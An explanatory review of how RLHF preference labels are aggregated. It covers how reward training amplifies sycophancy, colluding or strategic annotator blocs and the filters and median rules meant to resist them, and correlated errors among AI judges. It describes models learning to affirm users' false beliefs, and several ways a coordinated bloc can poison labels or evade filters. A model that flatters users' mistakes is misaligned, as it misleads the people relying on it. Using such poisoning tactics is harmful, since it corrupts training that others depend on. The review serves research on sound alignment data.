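Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is false. Annotators who find agreement pleasant can teach a model this tendency through their labels. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on such labels makes a model more sycophantic.

In the ideal case, training with drift penalty λ weights each response by e^(r/λ), where r is its reward. For a prompt that contains a false belief, the change in how often the model agrees is therefore

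covariance of agreement and e^(r/λ) / average of e^(r/λ)

The covariance and the average are taken over the responses the starting model would write. Sycophancy rises if responses that agree with the user are overrepresented among those with high rewards. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, sycophancy changes little because the model produces little agreement to amplify.

When the penalty is strong, the condition simplifies, and sycophancy rises if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap to the comparisons in which one response agrees and the other corrects. They average, over these pairs, the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing response. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators' preferences, agreeing responses have the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds are positive.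 If the fit is imperfect, a large enough positive average still guarantees the gap.

A few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones, so winning most comparisons doesn't guarantee a positive average. Strong optimization gives the highest rewards even more influence. An invented example shows both effects. A model starts out correcting a user's false belief half the time and otherwise agrees, using one of ten equally likely responses. When annotators compare each of the ten with the correction, nine each win 40% of the time, but the tenth is so flattering that it wins 95%.

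With single labels, the average lead of the agreeing responses is −0.07, so training with a very strong penalty would slightly reduce agreement. With a penalty of 1, however, training raises the odds of the flattering response over the correction nineteenfold, and the model agrees 71% of the time instead of 50%, so the bias can arise without voting.

With nine-vote labels, each of the nine ordinary responses wins 27% of the time, and the flattering one wins more than 99.99%. The average lead becomes +0.12, so even very gentle training increases agreement. If the developer raises the penalty to 2.5 to offset the general inflation of scores, the model still agrees 87% of the time. A real reward model could not learn such an extreme lead from a modest number of comparisons, so the example exaggerates the size of the effect. But it shows how voting can strengthen a bias that annotators share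 strongly on a few responses, even when they lean the other way on most.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreeing with the user. They took factual questions and either added a user's mistaken suggestion or had the user challenge the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of prompts.

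They then sampled several responses to each prompt from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where the rewards favored agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence that the reward gap predicts the direction of the change. The experiment didn't test voting directly, because the researchers didn't compare reward models trained on single labels with models trained on majority labels. The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimization.

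Shapira and colleagues suggest one reason why extra annotators might help. People who label responses to their own prompts may favor answers that repeat their own misconceptions. Independent annotators would hold those misconceptions less often, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that using them would produce less sycophantic models. If they are right, adding outside voters would dilute this source of bias, but replacing the prompt's author with one outside annotator would remove it with fewer labels.

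The researchers also derive a correction to the reward. It subtracts a penalty from every response that agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop such agreement from increasing. In the invented example with single labels, the penalty would be 0.92 points. The correction leaves the annotators' votes unchanged, but it requires a reliable way to detect both the false belief and a response's agreement with it.

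### Annotators under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a shared bias that depends on the annotators' working conditions, whereas sycophancy depends on what a response says about the user's belief. Annotators who have spent hours reading about abuse or self-harm may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They could encounter this material in the comparisons themselves or carry the strain over from other work, such as content moderation.

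The usual quality checks might miss this, because strained annotators would agree with one another. The bias does not depend on their errors being correlated, however. In the earlier example, strained annotators turn an even preference into 53% for the comforting response either way. Correlation lowers the effective number of votes, which makes the size of the shift harder to estimate. If nine annotators drawn independently from this workforce vote on each comparison, the comforting response wins about 57% of the majority labels, and its fitted lead rises from 0.12 to 0.30.

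The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't measure its effect on preference labels. They say that if strain does affect labels, annotators' preferences should drift during a session and as their exposure to distressing material grows. The hypothesis becomes less likely if labels stay stable over time after accounting for topics, guidelines and model changes.

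A developer could test whether strain causes shared errors by having rested and strained annotators label the same comparisons. A difference between rested and strained annotators would be much more informative than high agreement among either. If all annotators work under the same conditions, having several of them label the same comparisons can't reveal the effect of strain.

### Systematic and random contamination

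*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) directly compared shared distortions with random noise. Ten AI judges scored 2,000 responses on qualities such as truthfulness and clarity. In place of human ratings, a language model playing 14 characters, from a child to a professor, gave overall scores from 0 to 10. The researchers then trained two small models, called aggregators, to predict a character's overall score from the judges' scores.

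When trained on uncorrupted scores, the aggregators explained about 57% of the variation in the characters' scores. The simple average of the ten judges explained 50%, and the best single judge 35%, so combining judges helped. The researchers then corrupted some of the characters' scores in the training data. With random variation of three points in 30% of the data, the aggregators still explained more than 50%. When half the data came from characters who scored up to two points too high or too low, or who avoided extreme scores, the aggregators explained less than 40%.

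As the theory predicts, the systematic errors did more damage than the random ones, although they were smaller. But the quoted figures are for different levels of contamination, so their difference overstates the contrast. The test also used scores rather than comparisons. An annotator who scores every response two points too high still ranks them correctly, so this bias disappears when the annotator picks the better of two. A bias towards length or flattery remains, because it affects one response more than the other.

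Averaging the 14 characters' scores made them easier to predict, and the better aggregator explained almost 70% of the variation. This shows that averaging removed differences between characters, but not that it made the scores more accurate. If all 14 had overrated confident answers, the average would have kept that error and the aggregator could have learned it.

Sprejer and colleagues also distorted the judges' scores while leaving the characters' scores intact. The simple average lost up to 40% of its explanatory power, whereas the trained aggregators remained fairly stable. These aggregators had learned how each judge's scores related to a target without that distortion. A developer can counter a shared bias the same way, by using people or methods unlikely to have it, such as experts who verify the facts, to check some comparisons. A few hundred such checks can reveal an error that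 thousands more votes from the original annotators would only reinforce.

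## The case for rules that withstand coordinated annotators

Coordinated annotators, unlike those who only share a bias, can study the rule that combines the votes before choosing which comparisons to target. Proponents of robust aggregation therefore judge a rule by the most damage a bloc of a given size could do, which is a much stricter test than average accuracy.

### How many colluders a majority vote can absorb

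Suppose a share α of the annotators always votes for the worse response, and the rest independently choose the better one with probability p. In the long run the better response gets a share (1 − α)p of the votes. A large jury finds it only if that share is above one half, which requires

α < 1 − 1/(2p)

The limit is 16.7% at p = 0.6, 28.6% at p = 0.7, and 44.4% at p = 0.9. A bloc can win while casting far fewer than half the votes because some honest annotators vote the same way by mistake.

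The table shows what happens with nine annotators when the honest ones are right 70% of the time.

| Colluders among the nine | One annotator picked at random is right | Majority of nine is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 90.1% |
| 1 | 62.2% | 80.6% |
| 2 | 54.4% | 64.7% |
| 3 | 46.7% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 38.9% | 16.8% |

With two colluders, five of the seven honest annotators must be right for the better response to win, and voting still helps. With three, five of the six honest annotators must be right, and the majority becomes less reliable than one annotator picked at random.

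With single labels, the share of correct labels is still (1 − α)p, so a reward model fitted to them also starts scoring the worse response higher once α passes 28.6%. Voting widens the fitted lead of whichever response is ahead, from 0.18 to 0.61 for the better response with two colluders, and from 0.13 to 0.32 for the worse response with three.

Just below the limit, grouping can work better than using single labels for the same total number of labels. By the earlier rule of thumb, a majority label from a group with exactly two colluders takes nine single labels to produce and is worth about eleven. But if the developer draws each group at random from a large pool with the same share of colluders, some groups will contain three or more, and a majority label is worth only about six.

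A bloc's influence depends on its share of the votes on the comparisons it cares about. If annotators pick their own tasks, a bloc that makes up 5% of the workforce could choose mostly comparisons that mention its brand of running shoe and cast more than 28.6% of the votes on them. Random assignment keeps its share of those votes close to 5%.

### When agreement passes for competence

Weighting annotators by how well they agree with one another, as the spectral method does, can let fewer colluders corrupt the result. The method assumes that annotators' errors are independent, which colluders can exploit.

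Suppose seven honest annotators have p = 0.7, and three colluders always give the same label by following a script unrelated to quality, such as choosing the response whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet. Suppose also that each response is equally likely to be better, the script picks each response half the time, and there are enough comparisons for the averages to settle.

With votes coded as ±1, the average product is 0.16 for two honest annotators, 1 for two colluders, and 0 for an honest annotator and a colluder. The table of covariances therefore splits into two separate blocks. Once the method has filled in the diagonal to fit each block, each block has its own main eigenvector. The matching eigenvalue measures how much of the table that eigenvector accounts for:

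- honest annotators: 7 × 0.16 = 1.12
- colluders: 3 × 1 = 3

The leading eigenvector puts all the weight on the colluders and none on the honest annotators, so the final labels follow alphabetical order and are right half the time. A simple majority vote of the ten annotators, with ties broken by a coin toss, would be right 74% of the time, and one annotator picked at random would be right 64% of the time.

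In general, the colluders take over when they number more than (2p − 1)² times the honest annotators. At p = 0.7 the threshold ratio is 0.16, so three colluders could take over a crowd with as many as 18 honest members. Colluders need to make up only about 14% of the crowd, half the share needed to defeat a majority vote.

A developer would notice three annotators who never disagree, but the colluders can hide by departing from the script at random. In the group of ten, their block still dominates as long as each pair of them agrees on more than 69% of comparisons. Honest pairs in this example agree on 58%, but InstructGPT's contractors agreed on about 73%, so a rate just above 69% would not look unusual.

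Colluders can also pass accuracy checks. If all three copy the labels of one careful member who is right 70% of the time, the method gives each of them about 4.4 times the weight of an honest annotator, so together they outweigh the other seven. They can then mislabel the few comparisons they care about, and the method will accept their labels.

### Filtering out suspicious voters

Computer scientists call a participant who may behave in any way "Byzantine". Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, designed a method for ranking items when some voters are Byzantine. Honest voters follow the Bradley–Terry model. Byzantine voters may work for a single adversary who knows the true scores, the honest voters' votes, which pairs the voters compare and the ranking algorithm. A voter asked twice about the same pair gives the same answer, so the developer gains nothing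 by repeating a question. The developer must also assign pairs to voters before any votes come in.

They start from Rank Centrality, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. It can be pictured as a visitor moving among the responses. At each step, the visitor picks one of the current response's opponents at random and moves there with a probability equal to the share of voters who preferred that opponent. The visitor therefore spends more time at responses that win more often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the time spent at each response is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. If 75% of honest voters prefer A to B, the visitor spends three times as long at A as at B.

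If 10% of the voters always choose the weaker response, A's share falls to 0.9 × 75% = 67.5%, and the visitor spends only 2.1 times as long there. Extra votes don't restore the 75%. Datar and colleagues prove that, for some sets of scores, this attack keeps the relative error above a fixed floor however many responses and votes there are, provided the malicious share stays constant. The attackers don't need to know anyone else's votes. The proven floor is very low, though. It is about 0.05% when the strongest response has three times the score of the weakest and a fifth of the voters are malicious. Experiments are needed to show how large the error can get.

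Byzantine Spectral Ranking removes suspicious voters before running Rank Centrality. For each response, it works as follows.

1. Choose a random group of voters and have each of them compare the response with all of its opponents. Count a vote for the response as 1 and a vote against it as 0.
2. Assign a plus or minus sign to each opponent. For every voter, add up the votes on opponents with a plus and subtract the votes on those with a minus.
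3. Find the median of the voters' totals.
4. Flag every voter whose total is too far from the median.
5. If there are more flagged voters than chance would explain among honest people, remove them from the comparisons with this response.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every possible pattern of signs.

Suppose honest voters prefer a response to each of its nine opponents 70% of the time. With all signs positive, an honest voter typically totals 6, and a voter who always rejects the response totals 0. With a cutoff distance of 4, the filter flags that voter and almost no honest ones.

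A subtler colluder might favor the response over four opponents and reject it against the other five. The total is then 4, which looks ordinary. But if the filter adds the results against the first four opponents and subtracts the results against the other five, the colluder's total is still 4, while a typical honest total is about −1. The filter must check every pattern of plus and minus signs because the adversary can choose any combination of opponents.

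This works because the median has to lie among the honest voters' totals, wherever the malicious voters put theirs, as long as honest voters are in the majority and nearly all of their totals lie close together. Malicious voters who stay close to the median escape the filter, but they can't shift the result much. Datar and colleagues don't try to identify every malicious voter, because removing someone who does little harm on one response would also throw away useful votes.

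The number of patterns doubles with each opponent, so checking every pattern soon becomes impossible. A faster version splits the opponents into small buckets and checks each bucket separately. With 200 responses and about 100 opponents each, this reduces the number of patterns to check per response from 2^100 to a few thousand.

### What the guarantee covers

Datar and colleagues prove that the error of both versions approaches zero as the number of responses grows, as long as honest voters outnumber malicious ones by a fixed margin and each pair has enough voters. For the faster version, the number of voters per pair must grow faster than the logarithm of the number of responses. The result holds even when a malicious bloc makes up almost half the voters, which would defeat a plain majority vote unless honest voters almost never made mistakes.

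No method can work reliably without an honest majority. Suppose exactly half the voters are honest and hold ranking X, while the malicious half votes exactly as honest people with ranking Y would. The votes would look the same if the honest half held Y and the malicious half imitated X. Any algorithm must therefore treat the two cases alike, and it will often be wrong in at least one of them.

The guarantee is too weak to be useful at realistic sizes. With a million responses whose scores differ by at most a factor of three, the proven limit on the relative error is above 3,000, while ignoring the votes and giving every response the same score would keep the error below 1. The theoretical cutoff in step 4 is also so loose that it could not flag anyone until there were about 10²¹ responses. Datar and colleagues therefore used a much tighter cutoff in their experiments, but their theorem doesn't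 cover it.

The simulations used 200 items with 100 voters per pair and tested four strategies for malicious voters. These voters followed one arbitrary fixed order, always chose the worse item, voted like honest people but with the answers reversed, or switched at random between honest and opposite voting. When about 30% of voters always chose the worse item, Rank Centrality's ranking had almost no correlation with the true one. This fits the majority threshold, which is 28% for the simulated scores because an honest voter picks the better item about 69% of the time on average.

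The filter gave better rankings against all four strategies. The fixed-order strategy harmed it most, but its error was still about half that of Rank Centrality. On real data from 5,000 people who each ranked ten kinds of sushi, the filter had a lower error for most strategies and shares of malicious annotators, though the ranking improved only slightly because several kinds were almost equally popular.

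These results are encouraging, but none of the simulated blocs adapted to the filter, which the threat model allows. The method also needs many votes on each pair, and every voter must compare one response with many others. Preference learning seldom has such data. The method suits a fixed list of items, such as a leaderboard of AI models, much better than a dataset with two responses to each of 30,000 prompts.

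### Annotators who misreport to get their way

Some annotators may want the model to suit them rather than to damage it. A rule is strategyproof if no annotator can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied what it would take to train on comparisons with such a rule. In their setup, each annotator has their own reward, a weighted sum of a response's features, and the developer wants to maximize the average reward across annotators.

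The obvious approach is to fit a reward to each annotator's labels and add up the rewards. Suppose Ann cares only about accuracy and Ben only about friendliness. Response A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and response B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on friendliness. If both annotators label honestly, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If Ann labels as though she disliked friendliness as much as she likes accuracy, her negative weight on friendliness cancels Ben's positive one. B then wins by 0.75 to 0.5, which raises Ann's reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers Ben's from 0.5 to 0.

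Maximizing the reward of the worst-off annotator doesn't prevent manipulation, because an annotator can pretend to be worse off than they are. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that MaxMin-RLHF, which follows this principle, is vulnerable to this kind of lie.

A single strategic annotator can do almost unlimited damage under the additive rule. Suppose nine annotators each have a mild preference for accurate answers, with a weight of 1, and a tenth always picks the response with more emoji. Under the Bradley–Terry model, perfect consistency implies an extremely strong preference, so the tenth annotator's fitted weight could easily exceed 9 and outweigh the other nine combined. Even an annotator who doesn't care about emoji could benefit from lying this way if the responses with emoji also happen to have something they do want.

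### Taking the median of annotators' preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in general, any strategyproof rule can end up with an average reward k times lower than the best possible, where k is the number of annotators. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which the only strategyproof way to choose among three or more options is, roughly, to let one fixed voter decide. Suppose ten annotators each have a different favorite worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all ten value the same second choice at almost 1. The second choice gives a total of nearly 10, but if one annotator decides, they will pick their own favorite, for a total of 1.

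The paper avoids this result by making the strong assumption that the developer can raise or lower each feature of the model's behavior independently. The choice then becomes a set of separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model should be friendlier. The paper's method is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates).

1. Fit feature weights to each annotator's labels separately.
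2. Put a margin of error around each annotator's weights, which shrinks as they label more comparisons.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators, and do this for every combination of weights within the margins.
4. Score each possible model by the least favorable of these medians, and choose the model with the highest score.

Suppose five annotators' weights on friendliness are −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The average is 0.6 and the median is 1, so both rules favor a friendlier model. If the first annotator exaggerates and reports −20, the average drops to −3 and the model becomes less friendly, while the median remains 1. An annotator can move the median only by reporting a weight on the other side of it, which moves it further from what they want.

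With exact weights, the rule would be strategyproof under the paper's assumption. Estimated weights leave a small incentive to misreport, because an estimate can have the wrong sign and exaggerating makes that less likely. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the most an annotator can gain is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each annotator labels, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the possible gain. The comparisons must also cover all the behavior the model could learn, since misreporting might steer training toward any of it.

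The loss of average reward has an upper limit proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

again ignoring logarithms. The first term comes from using the median in place of the average, and the second from errors in the estimated weights. Adding annotators reduces the first term but increases the second. With a fixed total of N labels, the two balance when the number of annotators is about the fourth root of N, which would be 13 for 30,000 labels if all the constants were equal. Even then, it takes 256 times as many labels to halve the limit. The actual loss may be much smaller, but Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments that would show it.

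The first term also depends on the proof's assumption that the median approaches the average when there are many annotators. That holds if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not if they are lopsided. If 90% of annotators slightly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and 10% value it at 2, the average is +0.11 and the median is −0.1. Adding more annotators won't close that gap. The median protects against annotators who exaggerate how much they care, but it does so by discounting strong preferences even when they are sincere.

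### Blocs that trade votes

Strategyproofness concerns one annotator acting alone. Coordinated annotators can still profit under the median rule by trading votes. In this example the developer can turn each of two features up or down by the same amount, and the annotators' true weights are:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | −1 |
| Ben | −1 | 3 |
| Cal | −4 | −4 |
| Median | −1 | −1 |

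If everyone is honest, the model turns both features down. Ann and Ben each get −2 and Cal gets 8, for a total of 4. Neither Ann nor Ben can improve on this alone. But if they both agree to report positive weights on both features, the medians become positive and the model turns both features up. Ann and Ben now get 2 each, Cal gets −8, and the total falls to −4.

Even so, fitting each annotator separately gives useful protection against a bloc that only wants to do damage. Suppose honest annotators make random mistakes and judge a quality such as accuracy correctly 70% of the time. If one of them labels 25 comparisons that differ mainly in accuracy, there is a 98% chance that most of those labels are correct. Taking the median across annotators is then like holding a vote among people who are right 98% of the time, so the bloc needs about 49% of the annotators to win, compared with 28.6%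 in a vote on single comparisons. Datar and colleagues' filter benefits from the same effect because it adds up each voter's answers before taking the median.

This kind of grouping can work even when annotators label different prompts and each comparison has only one label, as long as the developer records who gave each label and every annotator labels enough comparisons. Like other kinds of averaging, though, it doesn't correct mistakes that annotators share.

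### Ordinary training as a random choice of annotator

Training one reward model on everyone's labels is strategyproof under certain conditions. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved that the resulting model has the same average effect on each person's welfare as a lottery. For each question, the lottery draws one of the annotators who label that kind of question and gives the answer that person would choose.

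Whether annotators can gain by lying in the lottery depends on what honest labeling means. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a slight preference for A might honestly label it as better only 60% of the time. They can gain by exaggerating, because choosing A every time raises its chance of winning whenever the lottery draws them. But if annotators always choose the response they prefer, their labels already favor it as strongly as possible. A false label then matters only when the lottery draws the person who gave it, and it gives them the answer they like less. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that training becomes strategyproof as labels approach this deterministic limit. If each annotator's share of the labels is also the same for every question, training amounts to a "random dictatorship", in which each annotator decides a fixed share of the answers.

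A single fit to all the labels limits each annotator's influence, unlike the additive rule that Ann exploited. As one annotator in ten, the emoji enthusiast supplies only a tenth of the labels, however consistently they vote.

The result assumes that preferences depend linearly on known features, that users ask the same mix of questions as the annotators saw, and that the model gives each answer with its fitted probability. Reinforcement learning with a weak drift penalty raises the favored answer's probability well above the fitted value, so the guarantee may not hold after ordinary training.

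Under the lottery, a bloc's influence is proportional to its size. If 30% of annotators always choose the worse response and the rest are right 70% of the time, the model gives the better response 49% of the time, while a very large jury would almost never choose it. If the bloc shrinks to 25%, the lottery improves only to 52.5%, while the jury becomes almost always right. The lottery avoids the jury's sharp drop in accuracy when the bloc passes 28.6% of annotators, but it is less accurate than the jury when the bloc is smaller than that.

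A random dictatorship also doesn't account for how much people care. Its average reward can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible, for example when a few people feel strongly and most others have a weak preference the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only a limited loss in four sets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. In the chatbot data, from 2,387 annotators, some people still ended up worse off than if the model had answered at random.

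### An honest majority or a trusted check

Medians and filters rely on an honest majority. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated what happens as a coordinated bloc approaches half of the evaluators. The simulation used benchmark scores instead of preference labels, with many evaluators testing the same AI model and reporting its score. A filter discards reports far from the median, using a cutoff based on the reports' typical distance from it, and averages the rest.

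They took 100 real reports of one model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and replaced some of them with the same inflated score. Replacing ten reports raised the filtered average from 71.90 to 72.70, enough to put the model ahead of a competitor with 72.46. When they replaced 50, the filter kept all 50 false reports and only ten honest ones, which raised the share of false reports from 50% to 83%.

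The filter backfired because the false reports were identical. If the inflated score is higher than every honest one, the median of the 100 reports lies halfway between that score and the highest honest report. The 50 false reports and the highest honest one are then equally close to the median. That distance sets the cutoff, and most honest reports fall outside it because they vary naturally. The confidence interval also narrowed as the average moved further from the truth.

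Two other safeguards in this system are also common in annotation work. Evaluators commit to a score before they see anyone else's, which prevents copying but doesn't stop a group that agreed on its score in advance. The system pays evaluators more for scores close to the median. If a coordinated group controls the median, Yang and colleagues' payment rule would reward its members and penalize honest evaluators. Annotation platforms that pay for agreement have the same weakness.

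Without an honest majority, a developer needs some labels from a source they already trust. They can hide a few comparisons with known answers among the ordinary ones, which can expose colluding annotators even when they outnumber everyone else. If honest annotators are right 70% of the time, fewer than one in 600 would get at least eight of ten hidden comparisons wrong, while a colluder who always chooses the worse response would get all ten wrong.

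But the checks have to cover whatever the bloc is targeting. If only 1% of comparisons mention the brand of running shoe, ten randomly chosen checks have less than a 10% chance of including one that does. A developer can write checks for the targets they think of, but the bloc can choose others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) still lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the unsolved problems of learning from many people's preferences.

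## How correlated annotators' errors are

Nine annotators' votes can carry as much information as nine independent votes or barely more than one, depending on how strongly the annotators' errors correlate. That correlation has to be measured, and researchers have measured it much more thoroughly for AI judges than for people, because having a model label thousands of items costs little.

### Nine judges, two effective votes

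In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave the same items to nine AI models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For two of the three main datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For the third, AlphaNLI, they chose which of two explanations fits a story better. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. Each dataset supplied 1,000 items, with equal shares of low, medium and high human disagreement.

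On MNLI, the judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, which gives the panel 2.18 effective votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had kept their individual error rates but erred independently.

Unanimous labels were also much less reliable than they would be if the judges' errors were independent. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02%. Two independent judges of the panel's average accuracy would be wrong about 10% of the time when they agreed, assuming their errors were split evenly between the two wrong labels.

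The 94% prediction already adjusts for differences in item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed. This adjustment explained only 7% of the shortfall, but it would miss items that are easy for people and hard for every model. Some of the shared "errors" may also be reasonable disagreements with the human majority. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset that divided people most.

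A fourth test is closer to preference labeling. It used 1,000 response pairs from RewardBench, which has reference answers for which response is better, so it doesn't rely on a vote of 100 people. The judges were much more accurate on these pairs, but they had only 1.99 effective votes.

| Dataset | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority if independent | Actual majority | Best single judge |
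|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the answers left the MNLI figure between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

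More sophisticated weighting didn't help much either. Dawid–Skene, which estimates each judge's reliability without reference answers, lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed about a tenth of the gap between the majority vote's actual and predicted accuracy. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy changed almost nothing. Setting the weights from the measured correlations raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

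Kohli concludes that the correlated judges are the problem and that no weighting scheme can fix it. The first claim is well supported, but the second goes too far, because putting all the weight on the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI and 41% on RewardBench. However, a developer would need reference answers to find better weights.

### Different developers, similar mistakes

Using models from several companies may not produce independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More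 accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

For preference labels, the useful measure is whether judges are wrong on the same comparisons. Agreement on the wrong option isn't useful, because two wrong votes between A and B always match. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured these shared errors in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Their main panel of ten judges, made up of five small open-weight models with two kinds of prompt each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and 3.5 effective votes. On 400 RewardBench pairs, newer and stronger models were more accurate but shared more of their errors.

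| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven of the above | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three companies, yet they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In Kohli's panel, too, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs consisted of judges from different families. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and specialized decision models.

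More judges of the same kind add little. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on the three kinds of task that Kohli used and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. Choosing the panel's members more carefully did help. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with models that ranked 15th or lower made the panel's errors 25% to 56% more varied, by the paper's measure, and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The strongest models mostly voted alike, so the panel lost little when one was replaced.

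The effective number of votes measures redundancy but is a poor guide to which panel is most accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' results, the mixed panel has 3.8 effective votes and the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok has only 1.4, but the smaller panel's majority vote is right more often because its members make fewer errors for the vote to correct.

### Why panels can beat the average judge and lose to the best

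Kohli cites an earlier study that supports panels, PoLL (Panel of LLM Evaluators), in which groups of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. By Kohli's account, PoLL compared panels with the average single judge, whereas the nine-judge study compared its panel with the best one. In the MNLI data, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, clearly better than the average judge's 67.5%, but the best judge did just as well alone.

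The same pattern appears among physicians. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found that pooled diagnoses were more accurate than those of individual physicians, and that accuracy rose with group size, up to nine physicians. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that groups reading spinal X-rays were also more accurate than the average reader. They were more accurate than their best reader only when the members had similar skill, since weaker members can outvote a much better one.

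Models on an AI panel often differ in skill and make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was correct on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the average judge. With three judges, the vote beats their average accuracy if and only if exactly one judge is wrong more often than exactly two are. On 300 safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT, Claude and Grok averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

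A panel is therefore a reasonable choice when a developer can't tell which judge is best. If the developer has enough comparisons with known answers to identify the best judge, using that judge alone may work better, and it costs less.

### How much confidence a vote margin deserves

Developers often keep only the comparisons on which most judges agree, on the assumption that a wide margin means a reliable label. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out what a margin is worth when judges are independent and equally competent. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are

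(p / (1 − p))^margin

where the margin is the number of votes by which it leads. With 14 judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time on average. If the vote is 8 to 6, that falls to 84.5%, the same as for a 2–0 vote. A 9–0 vote would be right 99.95% of the time. Correlated errors make unanimous mistakes more common, so the formula then gives too much confidence to wide margins.

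The correlation can also depend on which answer is correct. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) studies judges that approve or reject single items, such as factual claims and computer programs. In its model, each judge's vote depends on a hidden score, part of which all the judges share. The correlation between the judges' scores can differ between good and bad items. When it is higher for bad items, unanimous approval may be a sign that the item is bad.

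The same thing could happen with preference labels if judges share a bias towards long answers. Suppose the longer response is better in half the comparisons. When it is, each of nine judges is independently right 80% of the time, so all nine choose it in 13% of cases. When the shorter response is better, the shared bias makes all nine choose the longer one in 10% of cases, and otherwise they err independently at the same 20% rate. A 9–0 vote for the longer response is then right only 57% of the time. An 8–1 vote for it is right more than 99.9% of the time, because the shared bias would have made the ninth judge choose it too.

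Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four screening tasks. Among open-weight models from different families, the correlation between hidden scores averaged 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, although the two values could differ substantially for a particular pair of models. For judges who are right 80% of the time, a hidden correlation of 0.60 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.37, close to Kohli's figure. In the simplest version of their model, even an infinitely large majority is then wrong with probability

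Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √r)

where r is the correlation between hidden scores and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the normal distribution function. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.6, the error falls from 20% for one judge to 14% and no further.

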